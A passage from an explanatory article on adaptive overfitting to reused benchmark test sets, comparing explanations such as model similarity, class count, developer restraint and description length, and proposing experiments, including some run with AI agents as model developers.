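These limits are far tighter than any the feedback count could give for a benchmark with thousands of users. But a margin of 2.9 points is more than three times the 0.8-point difference between the two networks, so it does not rule out overfitting large enough to reverse their order. The counting rules also rely partly on hindsight. Arora and Zhang compiled the referee's list of known operations in 2021, when they already knew which designs had succeeded. Their figure of one bit per character is based on how well modern neural language models compress Wikipedia text, and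 a referee with only 2012 knowledge would have no such model.

Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiments with AI agents are the most direct evidence that successful recipes can be described briefly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, one agent's recipe for training a language model changed about 30 default settings, yet other agents could reproduce its performance from a 16-token summary. An eight-token summary was not enough.

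### Where each explanation breaks down

The four explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them. They fail under different conditions, however:

| Situation | Similar models | Many classes | Restrained developers | Short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test set, two classes | Some protection | None | Weak, since few improvements are clear | Margin too wide to use |
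| Many criteria | Not measured | Weaker, since each model earns more scores | Fails | Holds |
| Automated search at scale | Usually holds | Weakens as scores accumulate | Fails if the program uses every score | Holds while recipes stay short |
| Model pretrained on test items | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the count includes the training data |

On a test set of 500 examples with two classes, the description-length bound gives a margin of 55 points for a 426-bit description. Similarity between models still helps, but only partly. Fregonara and colleagues found an inflation of 1.8 points on a small two-class language task, which is large enough to matter when methods differ by a point.

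Using many criteria mainly weakens the explanation that developers show restraint by reacting only to clear records. With enough criteria, nearly every new model can set a clear record under some weighting, so these developers may react to almost everything. The explanation based on the length of a model's description is less affected, because reporting scores on ten tasks instead of one does not make the description longer.

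Automated search also removes restraint if the program learns from every score, as Bayesian optimization does. Similarity between models is a better explanation here. Mania and colleagues sampled 20 network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10 and found an average similarity of 97.5%, which raised the number of testable models about tenfold. The models can also have short descriptions, since twelve settings with three digits each take about 120 bits. But a search that used test scores to adjust millions of network weights directly could produce a model with no short description.

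None of the first three explanations applies to a model that saw the test questions in training, because the information comes from the training data, not from test scores. Similarity may even be misleading, since models that memorized the same questions will agree more often. The referee method would in principle expose the problem. A referee whose knowledge ends before the training data were collected would need those data as part of the description, and a web crawl takes so many bits that the error margin would be too wide to be useful. The method no longer exposes the problem if the referee is a language model trained after the test set came out. For this reason, Bertran, Roth and Wu did not let their agents use pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where the pretraining data might overlap with the validation set.

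### Measurements that would tell them apart

Researchers cannot tell from ImageNet which explanation is right, because its models are similar, it has 1,000 classes, and its best-known models have short descriptions. They would need to change one of these features at a time and compare the error on the reused test data with the error on a random part that no developer has used. This is practical when the developers are AI agents, because researchers can restart them from the same point as often as they like.

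To test whether having many classes limits overfitting to the test set, researchers could merge ImageNet's classes into two groups and repeat the same search. They would need to keep the number of test images the same and the error rate similar, since chance variation in test error depends on both. If having many classes does limit overfitting, the gap between test error and error on new data should widen.

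An agent's memory can also be measured, though Arora and Zhang doubt that a human researcher's can. An experimenter could change one early score in a copy of the agent's record, let the agent continue from both the original and the altered record, and compare the later submissions. If the submissions soon became the same again, the agent would be progressive in Zrnic and Hardt's sense, and the speed of convergence would give an estimate of $\lambda$.

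To tell whether similarity or short descriptions keep the gap small, researchers need cases that have one without the other. The random routers can be as similar to each other as ImageNet models are, but describing their final vote takes about one bit per router, to record which ones did well. Allouah and Duchi's attack with these routers produced large gaps. For the opposite case, researchers could let agents choose among very different methods, such as nearest neighbours, decision trees and neural networks, each with a recipe of a few lines. If the gap stayed small there, similarity could not be the reason.
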